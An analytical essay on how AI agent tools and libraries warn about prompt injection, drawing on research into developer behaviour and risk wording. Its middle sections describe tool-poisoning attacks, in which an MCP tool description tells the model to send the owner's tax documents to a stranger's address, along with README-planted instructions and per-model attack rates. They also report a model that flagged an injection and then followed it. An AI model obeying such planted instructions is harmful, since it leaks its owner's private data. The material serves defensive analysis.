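In both commercial and open-source texts, the blunt warnings are about options that owners must choose, and owners who change nothing tend to get the mildest warning. Anthropic writes that a mode offers "no protection", but owners have to select that mode deliberately. OpenAI marks the option that removes the sandbox as "not recommended". OpenClaw's landing page assures people on the default settings that they are in good shape. A mild warning for default users is fairly reasonable for Codex, because the default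 includes a real sandbox. It is less reasonable for Claude Code, where owners have to turn the sandbox on themselves, and least reasonable for OpenClaw.

These products differ more in their default settings than in how they word the risk. With no changes to the settings, the command that uploads the tax documents would run in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. It would have to get past a classifier in Claude Code and a network block in Codex, and Windows would have no agent to run it. Large companies don't always choose the safer default, since Google leaves Trusted Folders off in the Gemini CLI.

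Diligence may not explain the whole difference. A coding agent can do much of its work in one folder without the internet, so OpenAI can cut off the network and still have a useful product. An agent that handles people's mail and messages would be useless under those restrictions. A company can also pay for a classifier to check commands, whereas a free project's users would have to pay for every check themselves. The division between commercial and open-source isn't clean, since Codex's own code is open source. Another project could study how OpenAI built the sandbox and copy the approach.

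### The case for general wording

A company's best defense of its general wording would be that attack rates change with the model. Anthropic has kept its closing sentence for more than a year while releasing a series of new models. In September, just one feature, auto mode, worked with models from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 up to the Fable series. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, resistance to persistent attackers differed greatly even between two Claude models. A single attack rate on a page for all Claude Code users would be wrong for most of them and soon out of date.

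Even correct numbers can mislead people, as OpenClaw's 0.5 percent could. A vague sentence at least contains no small figure that operators could use as an excuse to skip the sandbox.

The argument that detail helps attackers is weaker. A precise account of what a filter misses could save them time, but they can also install the products and experiment in private. Anthropic publishes a long list of what its classifier blocks and explains what the classifier can and cannot see, and OpenAI keeps the default instructions for Codex's automatic reviewer in a public code repository. Both companies evidently think such details help owners and researchers more than attackers.

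These arguments about rates and filters don't justify leaving out the consequences. What a hijacked agent can do depends on the files and accounts it can reach, and a new model doesn't change that. Microsoft's sentence about stolen data and malware contains no number, and it needed no correction between October 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic could tell Claude Code's users that a web page or file may cause the agent to send their private documents to a stranger, and that turning on the sandbox limits where the documents can go. This warning would stay true as long as "no system is completely immune" does, and it would give users something to do.

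## Agent-building libraries and how developers use security advice

Some hobbyists write their own agent with a library such as LangChain or smolagents instead of installing one. A working agent can take fewer than ten lines of Python. These hobbyists see no warning like OpenClaw's when they start, so they depend on the library's documentation and decide for themselves which protections the agent will have.

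### Instructions inside a tool's description

Many libraries can get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A server is a program that offers tools, and a host is the application that connects to it. When they connect, the host requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and inputs. The library adds all this to the model's context because the model uses the descriptions to choose tools.

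Suppose a hobbyist has built an agent that summarizes mail, and adds a currency converter from a server that a stranger published. In the tool's description, after a line about converting currencies, the stranger has written an instruction for the model to read the hobbyist's tax documents before doing anything else and send them to a web address. This attack, called tool poisoning, doesn't need a hostile email. The model has the instruction as soon as the agent connects to the server, and may follow it while summarizing mail, even if the hobbyist never converts any currency.

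### Twelve configurations and no filter

A library could check descriptions for such instructions before the model reads them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) reported that none of the eleven libraries it examined does this. It also examined a twelfth configuration, OpenAI's API without a library, as a baseline.

The researchers tested 18 models in the twelve configurations with 45 attack scenarios, a total of 9,720 combinations. Each agent connected to two servers. One was legitimate and had five tools for handling files and making web requests, while the other supplied the poisoned description. The researchers planted a file containing a secret in the agent's working folder and gave the agent a harmless task. They counted an attack as successful if a request reached a server they ran as a stand-in for the attacker's, or if the agent made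 a tool call that served the attack, such as reading the planted file.

By this measure, 22.9 percent of attacks succeeded. The rates for six of the configurations were:

| Configuration | Successful attacks | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completes the outgoing call |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It refuses two tools with the same name |
| LangChain | 24.2% | Descriptions pass through unchecked |
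| OpenAI's interface, no library | 25.3% | Baseline |
| CrewAI | 26.1% | Descriptions pass through unchecked |
| smolagents | 34.4% | The model sees tools as Python code, which may make attacks easier |

Eight libraries and the baseline had rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, so using most of these libraries was about as safe as using none. The two low rates, for Pydantic AI and AG2, are side effects of other design choices. Pydantic AI rejected 250 tests because the hostile server had reused the name of a legitimate tool. Without those tests, its rate would be 25 percent. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for its low rate, because the model still requests the harmful call and a different setup would carry it out.

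The planted secret reached the researchers' server in 255 tests, just under 3 percent of those that gave a result. That figure probably understates the danger. In about half of the successful attacks, the model called a tool on the hostile server, which logged the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would own that server and receive whatever the model put in the call.

The choice of model affected attack success much more than the choice of library. Attacks succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, 12.4 percent against GPT-5.5 and 49.7 percent against Amazon Nova Pro. Among models that anyone can download, the rate was 38.1 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 4.1 percent for Gemma 3 27B. But the researchers used the same attacks against every model and based them on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. An attacker who kept revising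 the description would probably do better, as the attackers in *BrowseSafe++* did against GPT-5.5.

The agent's commentary can also mislead a hobbyist who is watching. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model correctly pointed out the prompt injection and then followed its instructions.

Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a filter of the kind the libraries lack, which checks each tool description for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions, mostly because those contained instructions to use a neighboring tool instead. It missed attacks phrased as company policy or written in another language, and it couldn't catch any in a tool's results. Because adding the filter to a library would stop fewer than half of these known attacks, its absence is a less serious failing than it first appears.

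### What the three SECURITY.md files cover

SECURITY.md is the usual name for the file that holds a project's vulnerability policy. Shaikh and Montaruli found one for three of the twelve configurations, and none of the three covers tool descriptions:

- In the smolagents file, the developers discuss sandboxes for the code that an agent writes.
- OpenAI's file tells researchers how to report a vulnerability. It belongs to the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library that the researchers didn't test.
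- Haystack's developers exclude attacks that arrive through unchecked outside input and leave the checking to whoever builds the application, much as Hermes Agent's vulnerability policy excludes prompt injection.

The number of files is a poor guide to how well a library's developers warn people. LangChain has a security policy on its documentation site. CrewAI's developers describe this attack in their manual and warn that it can happen "simply by connecting to a malicious server and listing its tools". A newer copy, *MCP Security Considerations*, opens with a box telling developers to connect only to servers they fully trust.

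That warning is better than most of those for finished agents because it explains how the attack works and what to avoid. Yet CrewAI had the second-highest rate in the measurement. The experiment showed that the software doesn't protect developers who ignore the advice or trust the wrong server. It involved no human developers, so it didn't test whether the warning keeps people away from bad servers.

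### Who is supposed to distrust the description

The Model Context Protocol specification published in November 2025 states that descriptions of what a tool does "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The sentence, which was still in the July 2026 draft, doesn't specify who should treat the descriptions as untrusted.

The project's maintainers have been more specific about annotations, descriptive labels such as `readOnlyHint`, which marks a tool as making no changes. In a March post, they wrote that clients, the parts of a host that connect to servers, must treat these labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Programmers whose software skips approval requests for read-only tools should therefore have it ignore the label when it comes from an unknown server.

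A tool's written description is harder to deal with, because the model must read it to use the tool. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) place MCP tool descriptions in the lowest tier of authority, with web pages and uploaded files, and tool definitions written by the agent's own developer near the top. A library may treat both alike. *Tools*, Hugging Face's smolagents manual, explains that a tool's description becomes part of the system prompt. A description written by a stranger can therefore end up beside the rules meant to restrain the agent.

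The specification also requires the host to obtain the user's consent before running any tool, and users should understand what each tool does before they authorize it. Anthropic wrote the host that Claude Code users run. When hobbyists build an agent from a library, their own script is the host, so they take on the duties of both developer and user. Many won't know about these duties, since they can connect a server by copying an example without opening the specification.

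The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) admit that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level," a statement the developer gkanellopoulos quotes in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) similarly says that secure defaults have to come from the software that implements the protocol.

Shaikh and Montaruli asked the implementers. They filed five reports with four organizations, and all five were rejected:

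| Who replied | Where they placed the responsibility |
|---|---|
| Maintainers of MCP's own programming kit | The host, which should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Somewhere other than the library, which passes information on as it arrives |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen library | Whoever chose the server, since AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | The user, who should vet a server like any other outside service |

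LangChain's developers wrote of their library, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation." The researchers take the developers to mean that model providers should handle the problem, though the developers don't name anyone in the quoted reply. Only deepset promised to make its documentation clearer.

The developers have a reasonable case. A library can't know which servers a hobbyist has good reason to trust, and a filter that misses half the attacks could make people careless. But some useful measures don't require the library to judge a description. Willison asks the makers of MCP clients to show users each tool's description and alert them if it changes. An alert would catch a server that changes its descriptions after working normally for a month. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the libraries compares a description with the one it received earlier.

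The specification requires consent before each tool call, which gives limited protection. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that a hostile tool description reaches the model before anyone has approved anything. The owner then sees an ordinary-looking command with a harmful addition that someone new to the tool is unlikely to spot. For the mail agent, an approval request would help if it clearly showed the tax documents and the unfamiliar address, and if the hobbyist read it.

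### LangChain's and smolagents' advice beside their examples

LangChain is the most downloaded of the eleven libraries. Its security policy tells developers to assume that credentials "may be used in any way allowed by the permissions they are assigned", so if a database password allows deletion, they should expect the model to delete data. This advice is close to the test for adequate caution.

The developers also acknowledge the limits of protections that depend on the model. They write that fine-tuning and good "chain design" (how a programmer arranges prompts and model calls) can "reduce, but not eliminate" the chance of a mistake. A February 2025 copy of the LangChain policy uses almost the same wording. By July 2026 the developers had also suggested controlling outgoing requests with a proxy, which could stop an upload of tax documents whatever the model had read. However, they compare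 the model's mistakes to those of humans, who "can err". A beginner who reads that will prepare for accidents and may not think of an attacker, although the advice on permissions helps against both.

LangChain's quick-start example follows the policy only because its agent can't do any harm. In the version for LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, the agent's only tool is a made-up function that reports sunny weather for every city. Hobbyists learn from this example how to attach a tool but not how to limit one. They then attach a real tool, such as a function that sends mail.

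LangChain lets developers limit an agent by requiring human approval, which it offers as middleware, or code that runs between the agent's steps. LangChain calls this "one of the most effective guardrails for high-stakes decisions" in its guardrails documentation and recommends it for messages to outside parties. On another page, it invites developers to take the middleware they need and "skip the rest". A mail agent built on the quick-start will therefore send messages without human approval unless its builder reads further and adds that step.

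The problem is more urgent for Hugging Face's smolagents, because its main type of agent acts by writing Python code, which the library then runs. The README for the May version, *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), tells users to run this code in a sandbox and warns that the built-in component for running it on the user's own computer can be bypassed and "must not be used as a security boundary". Hugging Face's *Python code executors* also says that this component "is not a security sandbox". That is a welcome correction, since NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, had called the same component a "core security boundary".

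The demonstration at the top of the README for Hugging Face's *smolagents* doesn't follow the library's own advice to use a sandbox. The agent searches the web, and the code sets no sandbox option, so the library uses its built-in executor. The quick-start guide has the same weakness. Its first example harmlessly adds the numbers from 1 to 10, but in the second, the agent searches the web for the weather in Paris, again without a sandbox. That agent reads text written by strangers and writes code that runs on the hobbyist's computer. The link to the tutorial on secure execution comes fourth in the guide's list of next steps.

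Hugging Face may have left the sandbox out to keep the first page simple. The sandbox options are Docker, a cloud service account, or a more specialized WebAssembly setup, and a beginner who had to choose one before seeing any result might give up. An example about the weather in Paris is also unlikely to expose anyone to an attack. But people reuse the example for other tasks, and its code contains no reminder that the sandbox is missing.

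Neither the README nor the quick-start covers prompt-based defenses. The developers write about untrusted code, so readers must infer that untrusted text can become untrusted code once the model has read it. The same gap makes the advice on MCP misleading. In the manual's warning about servers, Hugging Face tells users to be careful with remote ones but says they "will not execute code on your machine". The server itself will not, but it can supply a poisoned description, and the agent may respond by writing harmful code and running it locally.

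The example above that warning carries a further risk because it starts a server on the hobbyist's computer and gives it a copy of every environment variable, the named values that programs read when they start. Many people store their API keys in these variables, and code in the smolagents README reads keys for several model services from them. A hobbyist who copied the example to run an untrustworthy server would give it those keys before the model had done anything.

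| | LangChain | smolagents |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection recommended | Narrow permissions | A sandbox for the agent's code |
| Protections that rely on the model | They reduce mistakes but don't eliminate them | Not discussed in the README or quick-start |
| Early example | A made-up weather function | Web search, with code running locally |
| Does the example follow the advice? | Yes, because the tool is harmless | No |

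### Where working code comes from

The quick-start matters because programmers tend to copy code that works. Acar, Backes and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016). They gave 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, four short, timed programming tasks in a laboratory. The tasks involved encrypted connections, stored data, communication between parts of an app, and permissions. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and a third only books, while the fourth could use any source.

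In one study, developers who used Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those who used the official documentation or books. But those who used the official documentation got significantly less of their code to work than the Stack Overflow group. Of the 139 Stack Overflow discussions that participants opened, a quarter were helpful for the tasks and only 17 percent contained secure code.

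The result helps explain why good official advice may not reach a finished program. A developer in a hurry wants code that runs and will leave a safe source for a more convenient one. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) reports signs of this outside the laboratory. Of the 1.3 million Android apps examined, 15.4 percent contained security-related code from Stack Overflow, and 97.9 percent of those apps had at least one insecure snippet.

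Later work suggests that better documentation isn't enough to make code secure. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar and colleagues had 256 Python developers attempt encryption tasks, each using one of five libraries. Thorough documentation with easy examples helped people write working code even with a complicated library, but the benefit didn't extend to security. In about a fifth of the tasks where the code worked, the developer wrongly believed it was secure.

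These studies concern Android and encryption, where a programmer can write a correct solution and an expert can recognize it, whereas no code can make an agent immune to prompt injection. The finding about convenience probably still applies to hobbyists, many of whom have less training than the professionals in these studies. But the advice to prefer official sources works only if the official examples are safe. The smolagents site is the best available source for its users, yet a hobbyist who copies its web search example gets an agent without a sandbox.

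### Warnings that appear when the code runs

A library's developers can also put the warning in the library. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* by changing a Python encryption library to print a message whenever a programmer made an insecure choice, such as a weak algorithm or a short key. The message explained the problem and, where possible, suggested replacement code. In an online experiment with 53 participants, the messages significantly improved security, and 73 percent of those who received the advice fixed their insecure code.

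This is a far better response than most warnings get, largely because of the message's design. Developers saw it as soon as they made the mistake, and they could fix the problem with a small edit. The design therefore covered almost every stage between seeing a warning and acting on it. In a follow-up study, *Listen to Developers!* (2020), Gorski and colleagues asked 25 professional developers what such messages should contain. Their requests included the location of the faulty code and a link to more detail.

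Placement within documentation matters too. In *"I just looked for the solution!"* (2021), Gorski, Möller and colleagues added security information to the Google Maps API documentation and tracked the eye movements of 49 people using it. Most skimmed the text and looked at the code examples. They found the security information sooner when it was near the example they needed for their task, and a ready-made secure example helped them write secure code. This suggests that a link to secure execution under "Next Steps" is poorly placed.

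The developers of smolagents could apply both findings. The library can detect when an agent has a web search tool and no sandbox, so it could print a message describing the risk and showing the line to change. Detecting this combination would be easier than detecting prompt injection because it depends only on the settings. LangChain could do the same when someone adds an email-sending tool without the approval middleware.

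The figure would probably be lower than 73 percent for advice to sandbox an agent. Changing an encryption setting takes seconds, while setting up a sandbox may require installing Docker and working out why the agent can no longer open certain files. The participants also saw the message during a short experiment. A hobbyist who starts the same agent every morning would see it hundreds of times and might start to ignore it.

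### When a coding agent reads the manual

Many hobbyists no longer read the documentation themselves and instead have a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex read it and write the program. The experiments on skimming and time pressure tested people, so they don't describe how a coding agent reads. An agent can go through the quick-start, the security policy and the linked tutorials in a minute, so the program may follow security advice that a person would never have found.

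A coding agent can also leave out security advice. Some instructions are now written directly for coding agents. One set, skills.sh's *langchain-fundamentals*, shows them how to build LangChain agents and presents human approval as middleware to add for "approval workflows". A hobbyist's mail agent will then ask before sending only if the coding agent adds that step unprompted or the hobbyist knows enough to request it.

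A warning that appears when the code runs may also reach the coding agent first. The agent could fix the problem at once, which would improve on the 73 percent, or turn the warning off as clutter. Either way, the hobbyist may never learn about the danger. The agent also can't decide how much damage is acceptable, since only the owner knows that the laptop holds tax documents and whether losing them would matter.

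Some evidence suggests that people trust code written with AI assistants too readily. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant used an OpenAI model from 2022. Current models write much better code, so people who use them may no longer write less secure code, but they may be even more likely to believe their code is secure.

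Attackers can also target coding agents through documentation. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in README files, such as a setup step that uploads a private file as a backup. A commercial agent installing the software sent out the private data in up to 85 percent of tests. The agent also followed links, so an attacker could hide the instruction on a page several links away from the README. None of the 15 people in the user study detected the planted instructions, and neither the 12 rule-based filters nor the 6 model-based ones caught them reliably without too many false alarms.

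A coding agent can't simply ignore instructions in a manual, because it has to follow them to install software. Developers now add harmless instructions written for agents. The newer copy of CrewAI's security page begins with an instruction to fetch an index of the whole documentation before exploring further, which makes sense only for a machine. The warning about servers that hide instructions in their descriptions appears below it. A hobbyist who gives this reading to a coding agent therefore needs to sandbox that agent too, and to do so before it reads the page's advice to use a sandbox.

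## What hedged wording and numbers convey

Developers usually hedge their warnings about prompt injection. "May" qualifies how likely an attack is, "significantly reduce" qualifies how much a protection helps, and "not completely immune" qualifies how much it covers.

| What the hedge limits | Example | What it leaves open | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Antigravity's agent "may" take unsafe actions | Any chance above zero | Studies of "likely", "unlikely" and "a small possibility" |
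| Size | Claude Code's protections "significantly reduce" risk | The risk before and after | A study of "slightly", "somewhat" and "a lot" |
| Completeness | No system is "completely immune" | Everything short of perfect protection | None |

Readers can't work out a number from any of these phrases. If attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 80 percent of the time, a developer could truthfully write that a protection "significantly" reduced the risk whether it cut that rate to 40 percent or 0.4 percent.

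Researchers have studied words for likelihood much more than words for size or completeness. Their test sentences were mostly about the climate, foreign affairs or official statistics, so applying their results to agent documentation is an inference.

### How people read "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines its probability words with numbers. "Very likely" means above 90 percent, "unlikely" below 33 percent and "very unlikely" below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the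 probability the writers meant, and the lowest and highest probabilities the writers could have meant.

One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the panel's conversion table. A third saw the panel's numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

The readings varied widely. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 percent. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, the same as for "unlikely". Three of the six sentences with these two terms also contained a "not", which could have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

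The researchers describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone else understands a probability word as they do. A developer who writes that an attack is "unlikely" to succeed may mean a 1 percent chance, while the reader thinks of 30 percent.

A larger study across 24 countries and 17 languages, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), also found that people read the panel's terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the study covered about 10,000 people, and only 27 percent of interpretations matched the panel's meaning, compared with 40 percent when the numbers were supplied.

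For warnings about rare events, this error favors caution. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 33 percent has more reason to set up a sandbox than someone who reads it as 1 percent. So vague wording doesn't always make people complacent, but a developer can't count on the error being helpful.

Two phrases that convey similar probabilities can also direct attention to different outcomes. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, asked 301 UK residents about a possible flood. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean a 19 percent chance and "a small possibility" to mean a 15 percent chance. But when they had to complete the sentence with a reason, 91 percent of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 21 percent of those who saw "a small possibility".

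Wording can affect what people do. The same paper cites a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". But in another of the paper's experiments, the wording of a warming forecast made no difference to how concerned people were.

None of these studies tested "may". Like "a small possibility", it draws attention to the chance that the event will happen, so "a web page may take over your agent" is probably a better warning than "a web page is unlikely to take over your agent", even if both are meant to express the same probability.

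People may also take a verbal hedge as advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. An owner who reads that protections "significantly reduce risk" may not know how large the risk is but still get the impression that it is fine to go ahead.

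### Numbers work best beside the words

Adding numbers to the words helps if people see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight statements from US intelligence reports. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the intelligence agencies' own scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent.

Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each statement. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one by dividing the shared part by the total span of the two ranges. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range was 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges shared 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53 percent.

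| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The link had little effect because few people used it. Only 47 percent of those who had it opened the table, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. These people were answering questions about what the table explained, so hobbyists installing an agent have even less reason to follow a link. Anthropic's deployment guide refers readers to a separate system card for attack rates, and many readers will probably never open it.

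Adding numeric ranges in brackets reduces misreadings but doesn't eliminate them. In the 2009 climate experiment, it lowered the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's range from 53 to 41 percent. The official US intelligence and IPCC scales also differ, with a 15 percent chance being "very unlikely" on the first and "unlikely" on the second. Agent developers have no shared scale, so hobbyists can't look up what a developer means by "unlikely".

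Documentation that gives a number should also define the event it measures. Budescu and colleagues recommend separating doubt about whether an event will happen from doubt about what counts as the event. They give the example of a forecast about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, where readers may disagree about what "large" means. OpenClaw's 0.5 percent figure has this problem because owners can't tell whether it is a share of attempts, of emails or of people attacked.

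### From one attempt to two hundred

Suppose that 0.5 percent really is the chance that one hostile email takes over an agent, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that the agent resists one email is 0.995. The chance that it resists two is 0.995 × 0.995, and the chance that it resists 200 is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is everything else:

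1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

On average, one email in such a batch of 200 would succeed, though some batches would have several successes and others none. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Hostile emails | 0.1% each | 0.5% each | 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

On the IPCC's scale, a single attempt with a 0.5 percent chance of success is "exceptionally unlikely" to succeed, but at least one success in 200 such attempts is "more likely than not". An owner who hears only the first description would badly underestimate the danger of leaving an agent in charge of a busy inbox.

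Real attacks aren't independent, however, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. If an attacker sends the same email 200 times, a model that ignored the first copy will probably ignore most of the others. In the extreme case, where the result depends entirely on the text, 200 copies have the same 0.5 percent chance of success as one.

Attackers who learn from their failures do much better than the calculation predicts. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, revised attempts defeated GPT-5.5 on more than twice as many tasks as independent ones would have. An attacker who rehearses in private may need only one email to defeat the owner's agent.

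The rate also changes whenever the owner switches models or connects a new tool, so the 63 percent figure is a poor forecast for any particular owner. It is still useful for correcting the impression that half a percent is too small to matter.

Even with a reliable rate, owners couldn't estimate their risk, because they don't know how many attacks their agent has faced. An agent may read dozens of web pages to answer one question, and hostile text on those pages may be invisible to a person. When an attack fails, the agent often just continues its task, so a year without trouble could mean that 200 attacks failed or that nobody tried.

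If many owners each faced 200 independent attacks, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, about 37 percent of the owners would escape unharmed by luck. They could easily conclude that their settings were good, and some would recommend those settings to other people.

Neither owners nor developers know how many attacks an agent will face, so developers can't give each owner a personal risk. They could publish the attack success rate after one attempt and after many, as *BrowseSafe++* does, and print the two figures side by side. Owners would at least see that the rate rises with repeated attempts.

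### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A developer may worry that a franker warning will reduce people's trust in the product or the company. The best evidence on this comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain or tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

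Across the experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the figure by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while a numerical range lowered it by about a seventh of one. Trust in the people behind the figure fell slightly with the verbal statement and hardly at all with the range.

The researchers then tried a range in a live BBC News article about unemployment, which gave the rate as 3.9 percent ("between 3.7% and 4.1%"). The 1,531 readers who took part noticed the uncertainty, but it had no significant effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

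*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign that officials were honest and competent, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

Van der Bles and colleagues found that adding the word "estimated" to a figure did not make people think it any less certain, so readers may well pass over a lone "may" too. In another experiment, they told people that the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. The choice of wording made no statistically significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, although the result was close to the threshold. If these words have so little effect, readers may learn hardly anything from "significantly" about how much a protection helps.

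These experiments were about official statistics, where uncertainty is normal and nobody is at fault. People may react more strongly when a company admits that its agent can send out a customer's files, because the company is describing a weakness in something it sells. But some loss of trust may benefit the agent's owner, since a warning is meant to make people less confident in their agent.

### What disclaimers do to reliance on AI

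Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports an experiment on whether such a notice makes people rely on the chatbot less. In the experiment, 186 medical students were given three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, labeled as ChatGPT's, in favor of the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and 15.3 percent of the time without it.

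The students were already skeptical, so the notice could not make them much more so. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The experiment is better evidence that such a notice adds little for wary experts than that it never works.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a disclaimer can help people distinguish good advice from bad. In their experiment, 400 people answered difficult questions, saw a language model's advice, which was often wrong, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On logic questions, people without the reminder followed good advice 1.17 times as often as bad advice. The reminder significantly improved this ratio, to 1.62. It did not significantly improve the ratio on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. The researchers also warn that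 people may learn to ignore a fixed notice, and each participant saw this one only a few times.

People's own accounts of whether a disclaimer influenced them are of little use. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people each rated about ten short advisory texts, some with a disclaimer and some without. On average, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.26 out of 5 when a text had a banner at the top, and still at 3.12 when it had no disclaimer. Some participants said a disclaimer made the AI seem honest, which would increase trust, but the sample is too small to show how common this reaction is.

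The content of a warning seems to matter more than its presence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false answers from AI systems. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one set of experiments, they helped people find errors in three kinds of task, but the evidence is still limited.

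Making an answer easier to check can also help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations, by contrast, made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

"No system is completely immune" is a general warning, the kind that does poorly in the review. A warning that agents can fail when they read text written by strangers would be closer to the more promising kind. The studies are only partly comparable, because the people in them could check an answer before using it. An agent may send the tax documents before its owner has anything to check, so a useful warning has to get the owner to change the settings beforehand.

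### A danger without a next step

In May 2026, OpenClaw's developers told owners that there was no "perfectly secure" setup. Such a statement could prompt owners to protect themselves or persuade them that protection is pointless. Psychologists study these responses in research on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to change behavior.

In the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992, people first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. If they think so, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. People who answer yes to both try to reduce the danger. Those who don't may try to reduce their fear instead, for example by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

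An experiment by Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) illustrates the value of giving people a clear step. Yale students read either a frightening or a milder booklet urging them to get vaccinated against tetanus. Some also received a campus map with the health center marked and instructions to plan when they would go. About 28 percent of the students with the plan got the injection, compared with 3 percent of those without it. The more frightening booklet produced no more vaccinations than the milder one. But none of the students who received the plan without a booklet about the danger went. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

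Reviews of the later research agree that fear appeals work better when they offer a clear and effective action, but they differ on what happens without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers and found that fear appeals generally work, and work better when they tell people what to do. They found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used a smaller set of more strictly chosen experiments and found that a threat changed behavior only when people felt able to deal with it.

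A warning that gives no clear step seems more likely to lead to inaction than to despair. "No perfectly secure setup" is also a weak fear appeal because it doesn't mention any harm, but it may still give people an excuse to do nothing. An owner could reason that because nothing is perfect, installing Docker would waste an afternoon, when a sandbox could have kept their tax documents out of the agent's reach.

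OpenClaw's developers did provide a step, since the same page included a restrictive configuration to copy. Anthropic also gives steps. In August 2026, its sentence about immunity followed a list of five practices for working with untrusted content:

- review suggested commands before approving them
- avoid passing untrusted content directly to Claude
- check proposed changes to critical files
- run scripts and tools in a virtual machine
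- report suspicious behavior

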